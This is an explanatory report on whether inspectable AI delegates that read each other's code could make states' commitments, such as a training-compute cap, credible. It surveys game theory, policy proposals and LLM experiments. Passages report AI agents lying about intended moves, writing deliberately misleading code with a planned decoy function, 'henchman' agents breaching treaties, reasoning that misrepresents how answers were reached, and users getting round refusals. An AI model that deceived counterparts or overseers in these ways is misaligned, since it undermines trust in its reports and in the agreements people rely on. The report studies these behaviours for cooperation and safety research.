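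Two of the pairings among eight of the programs are undecided, and simulations tested how much they matter. In each simulated population of the eight, programs with above-average payoffs became more common. When the necessary proofs were assumed not to fit, all 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation. On the opposite assumption, 959 did, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation stopped. DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium of this group. This suggests that DupocBot's advantages do not depend on the unsolved problem, but it is weak evidence about which delegates governments would choose, because states do not multiply when they do well.

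It is safer for a designer to avoid the problem by building a delegate that keeps the cap because it has found a reason to, rather than because it looked for an objection and found none. Others can verify the first kind of delegate more easily.

### Cooperation through simulation

A delegate could skip the logic and run the other side's program to see what it does. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust Program Equilibrium*, uses a small amount of chance to avoid the endless mutual simulation that Howard described. For the training cap, his program would follow this rule:

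*With probability ε, refuse runs above the limit. Otherwise, run the other delegate's program on my own code and do whatever it does.*

When two of these programs are paired, State A's program either keeps the cap at once or runs State B's, which either keeps the cap at once or runs State A's again, and so on. Each run ends the chain with probability ε, so the chain takes 1/ε runs on average. If ε is 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and only about 0.6 per cent of chains take more than 100. The last run always returns "keep the cap", and every run before it copies that answer. Both delegates therefore always keep the cap, even though each program includes a random step.

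The value of ε must also be low enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose State B submits this program and State A submits another, which breaks the cap with probability x when it faces State B's. State B's program breaks the cap only if it runs a simulation and the simulated program breaks it. The probability of this is y = (1 − ε)x. The simulation uses fresh random numbers, so State B's move is independent of what State A's program actually does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, State A can expect

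3(1 − x)(1 − y) + 5x(1 − y) + 1xy.

The first term covers the case in which both keep the cap, the second the case in which only State A breaks it, and the third the case in which both break it. State A gets 0 if only State B breaks the cap. Substituting for y gives

3 − (1 − 3ε)x − (1 − ε)x².

If ε is at most 1/3, neither of the subtracted terms can be negative, so State A's expected payoff never exceeds the 3 it gets by cooperating. If ε is above 1/3, State A gains by breaking the cap with some small probability.

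When ε is between 1/3 and 1/2, State A can gain by breaking the cap occasionally but not by always breaking it. Always breaking it (x = 1) earns an expected 1 + 4ε, which exceeds 3 only when ε is above 1/2, so a calculation that considered only this strategy would miss the gain from occasional cheating. With ε at 0.4, for instance, a program that always breaks the cap earns 2.6 on average, while one that breaks it one time in six earns about 3.02. That small gain is enough to upset the equilibrium.

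In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper and colleagues address two limitations of Oesterheld's program. The program supports only a narrow range of outcomes between two players, and it does not generally work for three or more. Part of the difficulty with three players is that if each program has to simulate two others, every run that doesn't stop starts two more. The expected number of runs multiplies by 2(1 − ε) at each level and keeps growing unless ε is above 1/2. In the two-state game, an ε that high would already make it profitable to break the cap every time.

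Cooper and colleagues generalise the program and prove that what it can achieve depends on whether the players share a source of random numbers. If they do, a folk theorem holds, so simulation can support a similar range of agreements to the one Tennenholtz obtained by comparing texts. If they do not, the new programs still support many more outcomes than Oesterheld's original, but no program that relies only on simulation can support everything Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Mutual compliance with a two-state cap needs no shared randomness, as the calculation above shows. States that wanted a more complicated bargain, or one with several parties, might need a public source of random numbers that none of them could manipulate.

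### Which method suits a state's delegate?

Simulating another program usually takes much less computation than searching for a proof about it. The simplest proof search tries every string of characters in turn, and with an alphabet of 100 characters there are 10²⁰⁰ strings of length 100 alone. Duclaux and colleagues describe the search as finite but impractical, and they established their outcomes by reasoning about the programs instead of running them. Critch and colleagues reply that a sensible search would not try every string in turn. If the first string each program tries is the proof that they cooperate, both finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that, with better search methods, an ordinary computer could run DupocBot against itself. States could help by supplying a suggested proof with their code, since checking a proof is far easier than finding one.

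A proof takes more computation but gives more protection. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, whereas Oesterheld's program cooperates with one with probability ε. Against a rival that always breaks the cap, a state using Oesterheld's program can expect a payoff of 1 − ε instead of the 1 it could have guaranteed itself. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the simulations. A loss of a few per cent would be tolerable for most agreements, but it might not be if a single unanswered violation could give the rival a lasting advantage.

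The two methods also differ in which opponents they cooperate with. DupocBot cooperates only with programs it can verify within its budget, so it will defect against a cooperative program whose code is too tangled to analyse. This gives a rival a reason to write clear code, but an agreement could also fail because of poor engineering. Simulation treats programs that behave the same way equally, however untidy their code is.

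States would not have to agree on a method beforehand. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that a proof-based FairBot and Oesterheld's simulating program cooperate with each other, and that the pair is an equilibrium. The reasoning is similar to that for two FairBots. Suppose there is a proof that both programs keep the cap. FairBot finds it and keeps the cap. The simulating program either keeps the cap outright or copies FairBot, so it keeps the cap too. A proof that both cooperate would therefore guarantee that they do, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists.

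Both methods need access to the other program, although Duclaux and colleagues also model delegates that learn only part of what the other program contains. A proof-searching delegate needs the program's full text and an exact account of what each instruction does. A simulating delegate needs only a copy it can run, so simulation suits neural networks better, because a computer can run their weights even when nobody can explain them. But the copy must behave as the original will, and it may not if the program can tell that it is being simulated.

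## What would a state's delegate do, and who has proposed one?

So far the delegates have been programs that output one of two moves. Before a government could use one, it would have to settle which decisions to hand over, what the rival may read, and who judges the cases the rule doesn't clearly cover.

### The compute-cap example

State A and State B both have companies that train large AI models. Their governments agree that no training run on their territory will use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, an illustrative figure. Each government passes a law requiring data centres to get a permit for every training run, and authorises a single delegate to issue the permits. An applicant tells the delegate how big the run will be, where it will take place and whether it continues an earlier one. The delegate answers "authorise" or "refuse". It has no power to negotiate with the other state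 or change the limit.

Both delegates follow this rule:

```
size = operations in this run + operations in any earlier run it continues
if size is within the limit: authorise
reciprocal = check whether the other delegate, facing this one, refuses runs above the limit
if reciprocal is true: refuse
otherwise: authorise
```

The check in the third line can compare texts, search for a proof or simulate the other delegate, as described earlier.

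Each state may read the other's delegate in full, including the weights of any neural network inside it, and a log that lists the size of each run and the delegate's answer. It may not read the applications, which could reveal how a company builds its models. For now, suppose data centres obey the delegate and neither state alters its delegate after the inspection.

Only the first line clearly calls for AI. A company that wants to exceed the limit could split a run in two, describe it as weather forecasting or deny that it builds on an earlier model. Nobody can list all such cases in advance, so someone has to judge them. State A could therefore use a neural network only to estimate the size of a run and write the other four lines as ordinary code, which State B could check easily. But if the network estimated every large run at slightly below the limit, State A could break the cap without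 changing any other line.

Leskelä, of the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a similar trade-off for commitment devices in general. A very simple automatic device, such as the nuclear control system that the Soviet Union presumably built to retaliate based on sensor readings alone, can be credible because outsiders can see how it will respond. But such devices work badly in situations their designers did not foresee, and Leskelä doubts that they could represent most of the agreements that parties would want to make. Even a numerical cap, which is among the simplest arms control agreements, requires some judgement.

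### Four designs compared

Researchers have proposed four kinds of AI system that could make a state's promises more believable, but only one works like the delegate described above.

| Design | What the rival inspects | What the system decides | Does its conduct depend on the other side's agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates that read each other's code | The delegate's whole decision procedure | Whatever its state assigns to it, such as training permits | Yes |
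| Treaty-following AI | The treaty text, and evidence that the agents in use are the approved ones | Whether to carry out each of its state's orders | Only if the treaty adds such a condition |
| Respect for sovereignty in a model's specification | The published specification and, ideally, the models | Whether to help with requests that would violate another country's sovereignty | No |
| A jointly built arbiter | The arbiter, as both sides build it | Whether each side's commitment is sincere | Yes, because each side acts on the arbiter's findings |

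### Delegates that read each other's code

The compute-cap delegate directly applies the theory of program games. Researchers in cooperative AI, who study how AI systems and people can reach outcomes that benefit all of them, have suggested such delegates as commitment devices, but only in general terms, not as a detailed plan for governments. They argue that conditional promises are powerful but hard to make binding, because they commit a party to a complicated pattern of behaviour. Software can carry out such a pattern without anyone deciding again each time.

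Economists have long known that a principal can gain by appointing an agent with different incentives. A company might appoint a manager whose only task is to keep it in the market, so that competitors expect a fight if they enter. This works only if competitors believe the manager has that incentive before they decide whether to enter. Leskelä suggests that an AI agent's owner could make the agent's incentives credible by training it for a single bargaining situation and letting the other side watch the details of the training. For example, State B's engineers could follow the training of the network that estimates the size of State A's runs.

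That would be easier for a narrow delegate than for a general-purpose one. But Leskelä warns that even a thorough inspection of an agent can miss earlier changes to its surroundings. For example, State A might already have moved its largest runs to a building where no one applies for permits.

### Treaty-following AI

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, propose a much broader role than specialising in permits. A treaty-following AI is an agent that obeys its state except where an order would breach a designated treaty. It might plan logistics, analyse intelligence or manage a research programme, and it would check its own conduct against the treaty as it worked. If the treaty contained the training cap, an agent buying chips for State A would refuse to buy them for an oversized run, and an agent operating a data centre would refuse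 to start the run.

Maas and Olasunkanmi begin their case for this with a danger that AI agents create. They use "henchmen" to mean agents that are loyal to a government but ignore its legal obligations. When a government orders its officials to violate a treaty, some of them may refuse, talk to the press or worry about prosecution. AI agents have much less reason to do any of this. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines went along with requests to cheat far more often than people did.

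A henchman might also breach the treaty without an order, because it calculates that its state would benefit. Foreign governments could not easily tell whether a minister had asked for the breach, and might assume that one had. A state that intended to comply would then find it harder to convince others that it would. Treaty-following agents would therefore have to solve this commitment problem, which widespread use of AI makes worse, as well as the older ones that Fearon and Powell describe.

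Maas and Olasunkanmi sketch how such an agent could reason before it acts. Suppose a ministry in State A asks it to schedule four runs of 4 × 10²⁶ operations each and to merge the results into one model. Each run is within the limit, but together they come to 1.6 × 10²⁷. The agent would

1. notice that the plan may conflict with the cap;
2. find the provision that defines a training run and consider its plausible readings in light of the treaty's purpose;
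3. consult other relevant law, or the rulings of a tribunal if the treaty has set one up;
4. estimate how likely the plan is to be a breach;
5. refuse if that likelihood exceeds the legal risk that the treaty allows, and otherwise go ahead.

An agent that reasons well should refuse here, because the cap is meant to limit the models that come out of training. This safeguard could fail if the ministry gives each of the four runs to a different agent. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that each agent might then judge its own part lawful and blame any breach on the others. All four runs would then go ahead, even though every agent could see that the total was too large.

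The two states may also interpret the treaty differently. Government lawyers usually look for a defensible reading that favours their own side, and Maas and Olasunkanmi expect that states would want their agents to do the same. If the treaty did not say whether fine-tuning counts towards the limit, State A's agents might exclude it while State B's agents included it. Both states could then claim to comply while following different limits.

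The drafters could reduce this risk by giving key terms a special meaning, which the customary rules of treaty interpretation allow. They could also write far longer treaties than usual, with separate obligations for individual data centres, because an AI agent can consult a very long text each time it acts. For questions the text leaves open, Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest a tribunal whose rulings the agents on both sides would follow. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases to give the agents guidance before a real dispute arose.

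A sophisticated agent might also argue that it can ignore the treaty altogether, because treaties bind states and it is not a party. Maas and Olasunkanmi would close this loophole by stating in the treaty that it covers the agents, and by treating the agents' actions as the conduct of the state that deploys them. They think existing law on state responsibility can be interpreted to allow this without giving AI agents legal personhood, although some lawyers read that law as requiring human action.

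What State B would inspect is less clear than in the compute-cap example. State B could read the treaty and any instructions State A publishes for its agents, and it could ask for evidence that the agents' weights match those of a model both sides have approved. It might also read the reasoning the agents write out before they act, though that reasoning can mislead. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe tests by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, who asked language models how to identify rules of customary international law. The models described the correct method but had not used it to reach their answers.

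Maas and Olasunkanmi therefore consider a less demanding standard, under which the two states test the agents on many cases until both accept the results, without proving how the agents reach them. They hope this would be less intrusive than inspecting everything a government does with its AI. In 2025 they judged that agents were still too brittle for the scheme, and presented it as a design for more capable ones.

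### Why a treaty-following agent needs a reciprocity clause

A treaty-following agent, as Maas and Olasunkanmi define it, would keep the cap whatever the other state's agents did. If both states used such agents, State B could switch to ones that ignore the treaty and get 5 instead of 3, so a pair of treaty-following agents is not a program equilibrium.

Many treaties let one party suspend its obligations if the other breaches its own, and the training cap could include a similar clause. Such a clause would help only in the way repeated play does, because State B could still gain from a violation that stayed hidden long enough.

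To create a program equilibrium, the clause would have to refer to the other side's agents, for example:

*This limit binds each party's agents only while the other party's agents are subject to the same limit and follow it.*

If State B submitted agents that ignored the cap, State A's agents would then see this before anyone started a large run, and State B would get 1 instead of 5. Without the words "and follow it", State B could leave the limit in its agents' instructions but train them to disregard it. Those words also reintroduce the circularity of two parties that each promise to match the other, so the agents would need something like FairBot's proof or Oesterheld's simulation to settle on compliance.

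Legislators avoid the circularity more simply when they can count on courts to apply the law. Some American states have passed laws to award their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once states with a majority of the electors have joined. Each legislature can read the others' laws and wait for enough states to join. Two rival governments have no common court, so each could rely on the reciprocity clause only to the extent that it could examine the other's agents.

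Maas and Olasunkanmi leave open how far a treaty-following agent should consider other agents' likely actions when it judges its own conduct. If the clause were left out, a mistaken inspection could not end the cap, and states could still deter each other from cheating through reputation or the threat of ending the treaty. But the agents' code would not by itself make cheating unprofitable.

### Sovereignty in a model's specification

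As one way for the United States to reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how they want an AI model to behave. Developers train models to follow these documents, though the training sometimes fails. Patell and Guest compare the idea to an AI that follows the UN Charter, in which the United States has already pledged to respect sovereignty.

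In the compute-cap example, such a principle would limit what the finished model helped State A do, but State A could still train a model of any size. If the principle worked, the model would refuse to plan a devastating cyberattack on State B or design a weapon for overpowering it. A rival that fears a large training run mainly because it might lead to an attack could find this more valuable than a cap. The principle would be less useful to a rival that fears falling behind economically, since a model that refuses to help with attacks can still make its owner much richer.

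A rival can easily read the specification if the developer publishes it. Patell and Guest think it would have some value as a signal even if people in the United States could easily get around it. Institutional rules that made the principle hard to remove would strengthen the signal.

They also describe a far more ambitious version, called a foreclosure guarantee. This is an action taken now that makes it difficult or impossible for a state to do something later, whatever its leaders then want. An AI guarantee could limit capabilities, so that the country's systems could not design such weapons. It could instead shape what Patell and Guest call propensities, so that the systems could design the weapons but would refuse, even if the government ordered them to. If every American AI system reliably respected sovereignty, the specification would become a guarantee of this second kind.

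Patell and Guest see several obstacles. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and users often find ways around refusals. A rival would also have to verify that the systems it knows about would refuse, and that there are no powerful systems it does not know about. Ruling out hidden systems may require tracking large amounts of computing hardware across the country. A compute-cap delegate faces the same problem, since State B has to know that no data centre in State A operates outside the permit system.

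Ordinary research is another obstacle, though a training cap mostly avoids it. A model that refuses to design weapons may still advance materials science or biology, and the government could use the results against a rival without further help from the model. Preventing this would mean forbidding much useful research.

The sovereignty principle is unconditional, like a treaty-following agent without a reciprocity clause. State B could exploit it if the payoffs were those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Patell and Guest have in mind a different situation, in which a frightened rival might start a preventive war. In return, the United States wants the rival not to attack, and a rival that feels safe may not want to, so an unconditional promise can be worth making. A reciprocity clause might even defeat the purpose, because the state most in need of reassurance is one with no powerful AI of its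 own, which could not satisfy the clause.

### An arbiter that both sides build

If two delegates cannot understand each other, a third system might be able to understand both. Leskelä considers an arbiter that would have far more computing power than any of the parties and would judge whether their commitments were sincere. The parties would build it together, so each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it. It would probably have no goals beyond this task. It would not punish anyone, which might make it easier to accept than a central authority that enforces rules.

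Leskelä writes about AI systems that bargain on their own behalf, but the idea carries over to states. Only the third line of the compute-cap rule would change. State A's delegate would ask the arbiter whether State B's delegate refuses runs above the limit, instead of examining that delegate itself. State A's delegate would still base its answer on State B's delegate, so the arrangement keeps the reciprocity that a treaty-following agent lacks. Each state would have to show its delegate's weights only to the arbiter.

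Even a much more capable system might not be able to read a large neural network. Leskelä expects that the arbiter would have to rely partly on indirect evidence, such as the agent's origins and history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour. The arbiter would also be expensive and would have to grow as the parties' own systems improved. The parties would pay for it only while the agreements it made possible were worth more than it cost. Leskelä notes that the expense may be temporary if most of the valuable commitments come early and the parties then settle into a cooperative pattern.

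If the arbiter for a training cap has to be far more capable than the systems it checks, training it may require exceeding the cap. The two states would then have to exempt the most powerful model in existence, and each would want to be certain that the other could not take it over.

Leskelä suggests that AI laboratories or safety organisations could begin such a project, or that AI systems might build an arbiter themselves once they saw the benefit. A less demanding alternative is a chain of trust. If A and C cannot verify each other's commitments but both have good reason to trust B, B can vouch for each to the other. Among states, B might be a neutral country whose engineers have access to both delegates. That country would not need a more powerful model than theirs, but it would have to keep both governments' trust.

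### How far governments have gone

No state is known to have adopted or tested an inspectable delegate of any of these kinds. The closest product that Maas and Olasunkanmi mention is Defense Llama, a military model that Scale AI has marketed as trained on material that includes the laws of war. Such training may affect how the model behaves, but it does not give a rival anything to inspect.

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, are still arranging to talk about it. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI between their governments. In July, Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that binding agreements with real force were "probably not possible right now". He recommends that each country make its own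 AI safer out of self-interest, and that the two exchange methods for testing dangerous capabilities. Officials would not have to trust each other's promises, because they would learn from the discussions whether the other side understood a risk and had put serious work into it.

This is nearly the opposite of a reciprocal compute cap. Sheehan wants each government to act regardless of what the other does, and warns against treating safety as a concession to trade for access to American chips. This approach avoids the Prisoner's Dilemma where safety measures benefit the country that adopts them. It doesn't help where each side would rather race ahead while the other holds back, which is the case the compute-cap delegate is meant for.

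In September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to hold the next round of the dialogue in November and to open a communication channel for incidents involving AI, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, as ChinaTechNews reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the same report, President Donald Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails, for fear of losing the American lead.

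The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel does not commit either side to limit what it trains, and neither government has announced that it will let the other examine an AI system.

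Bessent also said that the talks should help keep human judgement "firmly in command" of the technology. A delegate that can refuse its own government's request for a training permit is hard to reconcile with that aim. Its supporters could answer that people would choose the delegate's rule and could withdraw from the agreement. But the easier it is for a government to overrule its delegate, the less a rival can learn from the delegate's code about what that government will do.

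## Do AI agents cooperate when they can read each other's code?

The evidence on inspectable delegates comes from experiments in which AI agents play small games for points. Most of these agents are large language models (neural networks trained on text), which can write programs and read short ones fairly well. They often cooperate after exchanging programs, but it is hard to tell how much of that cooperation depends on reading the code.

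### Predicting what a program will do

Seeing a rival's code helps a delegate only if the delegate can tell a program that will cooperate from one that will defect. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this ability in language models, using 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to check the predictions.

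The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini from April 2025, answered correctly about 88 per cent of the time. To test whether the models were relying on descriptive labels, the researchers removed the comments and replaced the names in the code with random strings. o4-mini still scored 84 per cent. Weaker models did much better when they reasoned step by step before answering (Mistral Small went from 40 to 80 per cent on the original code). The models did worse on programs that make random choices. The programs were only 76 lines long on average, and some of the strategies are well known, so they may have appeared in the models' training data.

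An agreement could survive an error rate of 12 per cent. Suppose State A's delegate keeps the training cap when it judges State B's delegate to be cooperative, breaks it otherwise, and is wrong 12 per cent of the time. With the payoffs used earlier, State B can expect 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 if its delegate always keeps the cap, and 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.48 if its delegate always breaks it. State B therefore does better by keeping the cap, as long as the errors are random.

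But State B chooses which program to submit. If its engineers find one treacherous program that State A's delegate always misreads, State B gets 5, however accurate that delegate is on average. The test provides little evidence about this danger, because the programs came from a public library and their authors were not trying to fool a language model.

### Writing programs for a rival to read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had language models write the programs. Both players used Kimi-K2, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025. Each wrote a short program, and the two programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as in the cap example. Each program received the other's full text while it ran. After each ten-round match, both models saw the scores and the opponent's code and wrote a new program, until each had written ten. The researchers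 repeated this process ten times for each pairing.

They also used the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid. A player gets one point for picking up any coin, but its opponent loses two points if the coin was the opponent's colour. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone.

Each agent had one of three sets of instructions. Selfish agents were told to maximise their own score. Cooperative agents were told to do the same, but to cooperate where they could, avoid deception and defend themselves against exploitation. Deceptive agents were allowed to mislead their opponents when it benefited them, including through the way their code looked.

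Cooperative, selfish and deceptive agents all generally scored best against cooperative partners. The selfish and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones, but only moderately. Selfish agents were the strongest in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied by pairing. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often than the others did, and were the only ones that regularly wrote misleading code, but they did not score much more than their opponents in either game.

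One of their attempts suggests why. A deceptive agent in the Coin Game noticed that its opponent always followed the same simple rule, so it could calculate the opponent's next step and choose its own move to suit. It planned to hide this calculation behind a decoy function that would look like an ordinary rule of thumb. But the program it wrote had no decoy and did the calculation openly, under bland names, so a careful reader would have found it. Kimi-K2 is well behind the best models of late 2026, which may be better both at disguising code and at detecting disguised code.

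Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's results don't clearly show that reading code produced the cooperation. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first of the ten rounds of revision and much less later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up as versions of tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates first, then repeats the opponent's previous move, and doesn't require reading any code. The study reports no comparison with agents whose code was hidden, so repeated play, which states can already use, may explain much of the cooperation. Readable code would matter most for a single decisive training run, where there are no earlier moves to copy.

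The researchers also ran simulations in which agents with above-average scores became more common, starting with equal numbers of selfish, cooperative and deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, selfish agents displaced the other two kinds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation survives there because tit for tat is easy to code, whereas a cooperative strategy for moving around the Coin Game's grid is hard to code. When Duclaux and colleagues ran similar simulations with programs they specified by hand, more transparency led to more cooperation.

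In all these games, the researchers guaranteed that the code each player saw was the code that ran. Two rival states would have no third party to guarantee this. Researchers have also done little testing of newer language models in such games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting language models to cooperate but left games with readable programs to future work.

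### Agents that adapt to each other

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar idea in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. One neural network cannot make much use of another's millions of weights as an input, so they write each agent's behaviour as source code and use a language model as an approximate interpreter. The model holds one agent's code fixed and rewrites the other's to score as well as possible against it. After each attempt, it receives written feedback on the score and on whether the code ran properly. The agents then swap roles.

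The method solved several coordination games and a grid-based foraging task that requires agents to work together. These results show that a language model can adapt one program to another, but unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, the tasks give agents little reason to betray each other.

An older line of research uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward. In one such experiment, reported in Hutter's *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), only the simplest learners fail to reach cooperation, although Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite it as evidence that transparent learners in general do not. Hutter's agents repeatedly play the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and adjust their parameters after each game. Each can predict how the other will respond to it and base its own move on that prediction. Each must also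 ignore the other with a probability of at least 0.001, just as Oesterheld's simulating program must sometimes ignore its opponent.

The simplest learners treat the opponent's parameters as fixed while they adjust their own, and they always end up defecting. Other learners take into account that the opponent is learning too. If θ_A and θ_B are the two agents' parameters and V_A and V_B their expected payoffs, State A's agent tries to increase

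V_A(θ_A, θ_B + η ∂V_B/∂θ_B).

The term after the plus sign is the change that State A's agent expects State B's agent to make next, and η sets the size of that change. State A's agent now has a reason to reward cooperation and punish defection, because State B's agent will then learn to cooperate. Pairs of these learners reliably reached mutual cooperation, and some learned policies similar to Oesterheld's program.

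The same foresight can backfire in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Hutter found that two learners can each try so hard to make the other swerve that neither does, which is the worst outcome for both. A negotiation over which state accepts the lower training cap could have this structure. The danger would be smaller for a delegate that only enforces an agreed limit, especially if it does not learn while in use.

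The choice of learning method can also become a Prisoner's Dilemma. In another of Hutter's games, two agents with a gentle method earned more than two with an aggressive one, but an agent with the aggressive method earned more against either kind of opponent. Governments that trained their delegates separately might therefore both choose the aggressive method. If they did, the dilemma that the delegates were meant to solve would recur in their training.

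### Announcements that bind nobody

Agents that cannot show their code can still announce what they intend to do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such announcements are. They used three models released between April 2025 and February 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move, which could differ from the announced one.

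A model's honesty in one game was a poor guide to its honesty in another. One of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, is a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The diners split the bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive meal, but they would all be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. In groups made up only of GPT-5.2 agents, 96.7 per cent of moves in this game differed from the announcement, compared with 15.3 per cent in a game where the reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in that second game, but did so 61.9 per cent of the time in one where somebody has to volunteer to take a loss for the group. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent across the games.

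Most of the broken announcements look deliberate. In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, more than 90 per cent of the agents that did so had already written a different move in their private plan. Those plans may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The planning prompt also had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have given agents the idea that the two could differ.

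Breaking an announcement sometimes helped the other agents. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Llama agents usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points, almost the 3 available from full cooperation, while groups of GPT-5.2 agents got 2.

Groups that mixed different models had worse problems. A single Llama agent dining with four Claude agents earned 0.02 points a round while they earned 2.62. It tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, but they then ordered the expensive one. Its average fell to −0.10 when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else. A state whose delegate believed a rival's announcements could lose in the same way.

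A program can make betrayal harder than an announcement can, as long as nobody can change the program after the other side has read it. But Shi and colleagues used different models and games from Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, so comparing their results does not measure the size of this advantage.

### Mediators and enforceable contracts

Tewolde and colleagues tested arrangements that included some enforcement. They used five models from 2024 and 2025, one of them in two versions, and four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without these arrangements, the recent models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated more often, about half the time in most of the games.

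One remedy was a mediator, a third party to which players can hand over their decision. The players know its full plan in advance. For the training cap, the plan could be:

*If both states hand over their decision, keep the cap for both. If only one does, break the cap for that state.*

If State B hands its decision to the mediator, State A gets a payoff of 3 by doing the same and at most 1 by acting alone. Of the arrangements tested, mediation is the closest to an inspectable delegate. The main difference is that a single mediator acts for both states, while each state would control its own delegate.

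A second remedy was a contract under which players pay each other depending on their moves. The models themselves drafted the mediators' plans and the contracts, and voted on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues compared these remedies with repeated play and with reputation, in which players meet new partners but can see those partners' past moves. The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, first when all models were equally common and then after simulated competition had made the higher-scoring ones more common.

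| Arrangement | All models equally common | After competition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | 23–32% | not calculated |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | almost 100% |

In theory, every arrangement except the first can support full cooperation. Mediators initially fell short of this, partly because the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, did not consistently hand over their decision to the mediator. A well-designed commitment device can therefore fail because one side does not see that using it is in its own interest. States could guard against this by having people decide whether to join and leaving only the execution to software.

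*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares contracts written in ordinary language with contracts that a computer can execute. In its game, two agents cross a four-by-four board, paying a chip of the matching colour for each coloured square. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards they need each other's help. Each can promise to pay for some of the other's later moves and then break the promise. Averaged over six models from 2025, the agents failed to make 32 per cent of the payments they had promised. The rate was 1 per cent for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and 94 per cent for the small model Qwen-3-30B.

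In some games the agents could negotiate a contract before they moved. For a coded contract, another language model turned their agreement into a list of squares and payments, and both agents had to approve the list. The game then made the payments automatically, and an agent that had run out of the chips it owed scored zero. Coded contracts raised the agents' joint score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal 79 per cent of the time with a coded contract and 61 per cent of the time without a contract.

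With a contract in ordinary language, both agents finished only 46 per cent of the time, less often than with no contract. A language model reread the negotiation at each turn to decide whether the contract covered a move, but misreadings do not seem to have been the main problem. Agents with these contracts proposed about half as many further deals as agents with coded contracts, and they often gave the contract as their reason for not trading, although it did not cover everything they needed. Governments could make a similar mistake by treating a narrow agreement on training runs as settling their other disputes over AI.

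On boards where only one agent needed help, coded contracts raised that agent's score by 68 per cent but did not significantly change the other's. A state well ahead in AI may likewise see little reason to sign one. The experiment was small, with five of the six models playing each board only once with each type of contract, and each agent played against a copy of itself.

### Scenarios that resemble decisions by states

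Board games and restaurant bills are poor stand-ins for national security. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on more realistic stories, though each still offered only two actions. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival decides the same. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept the limits. Across the 490 stories based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Opus chose the action with the best combined outcome for both sides 98 per cent of the time, and Grok did so 2 per cent of the time.

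The 15 models had an average cooperation rate of 47 per cent, far higher than Tewolde and colleagues saw without a mechanism. The stories seem to account for much of the difference. When Cobben and colleagues removed them and left only the payoffs, models chose the self-interested move about 91 per cent of the time. An inspector who tested a rival's delegate only on abstract games could therefore badly misjudge how it would handle real permit applications.

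The researchers also tested six models on all 1,535 stories with an added paragraph describing an arrangement between the players. A trusted mediator raised the share of choices that were best for both sides combined by 31 percentage points, from a baseline of 62 per cent. A binding commitment raised it by only 3 points. These arrangements existed only as text in the prompt, so the small effect of the binding commitment is weak evidence that a delegate with real control over its state's decisions would do little to increase cooperation.

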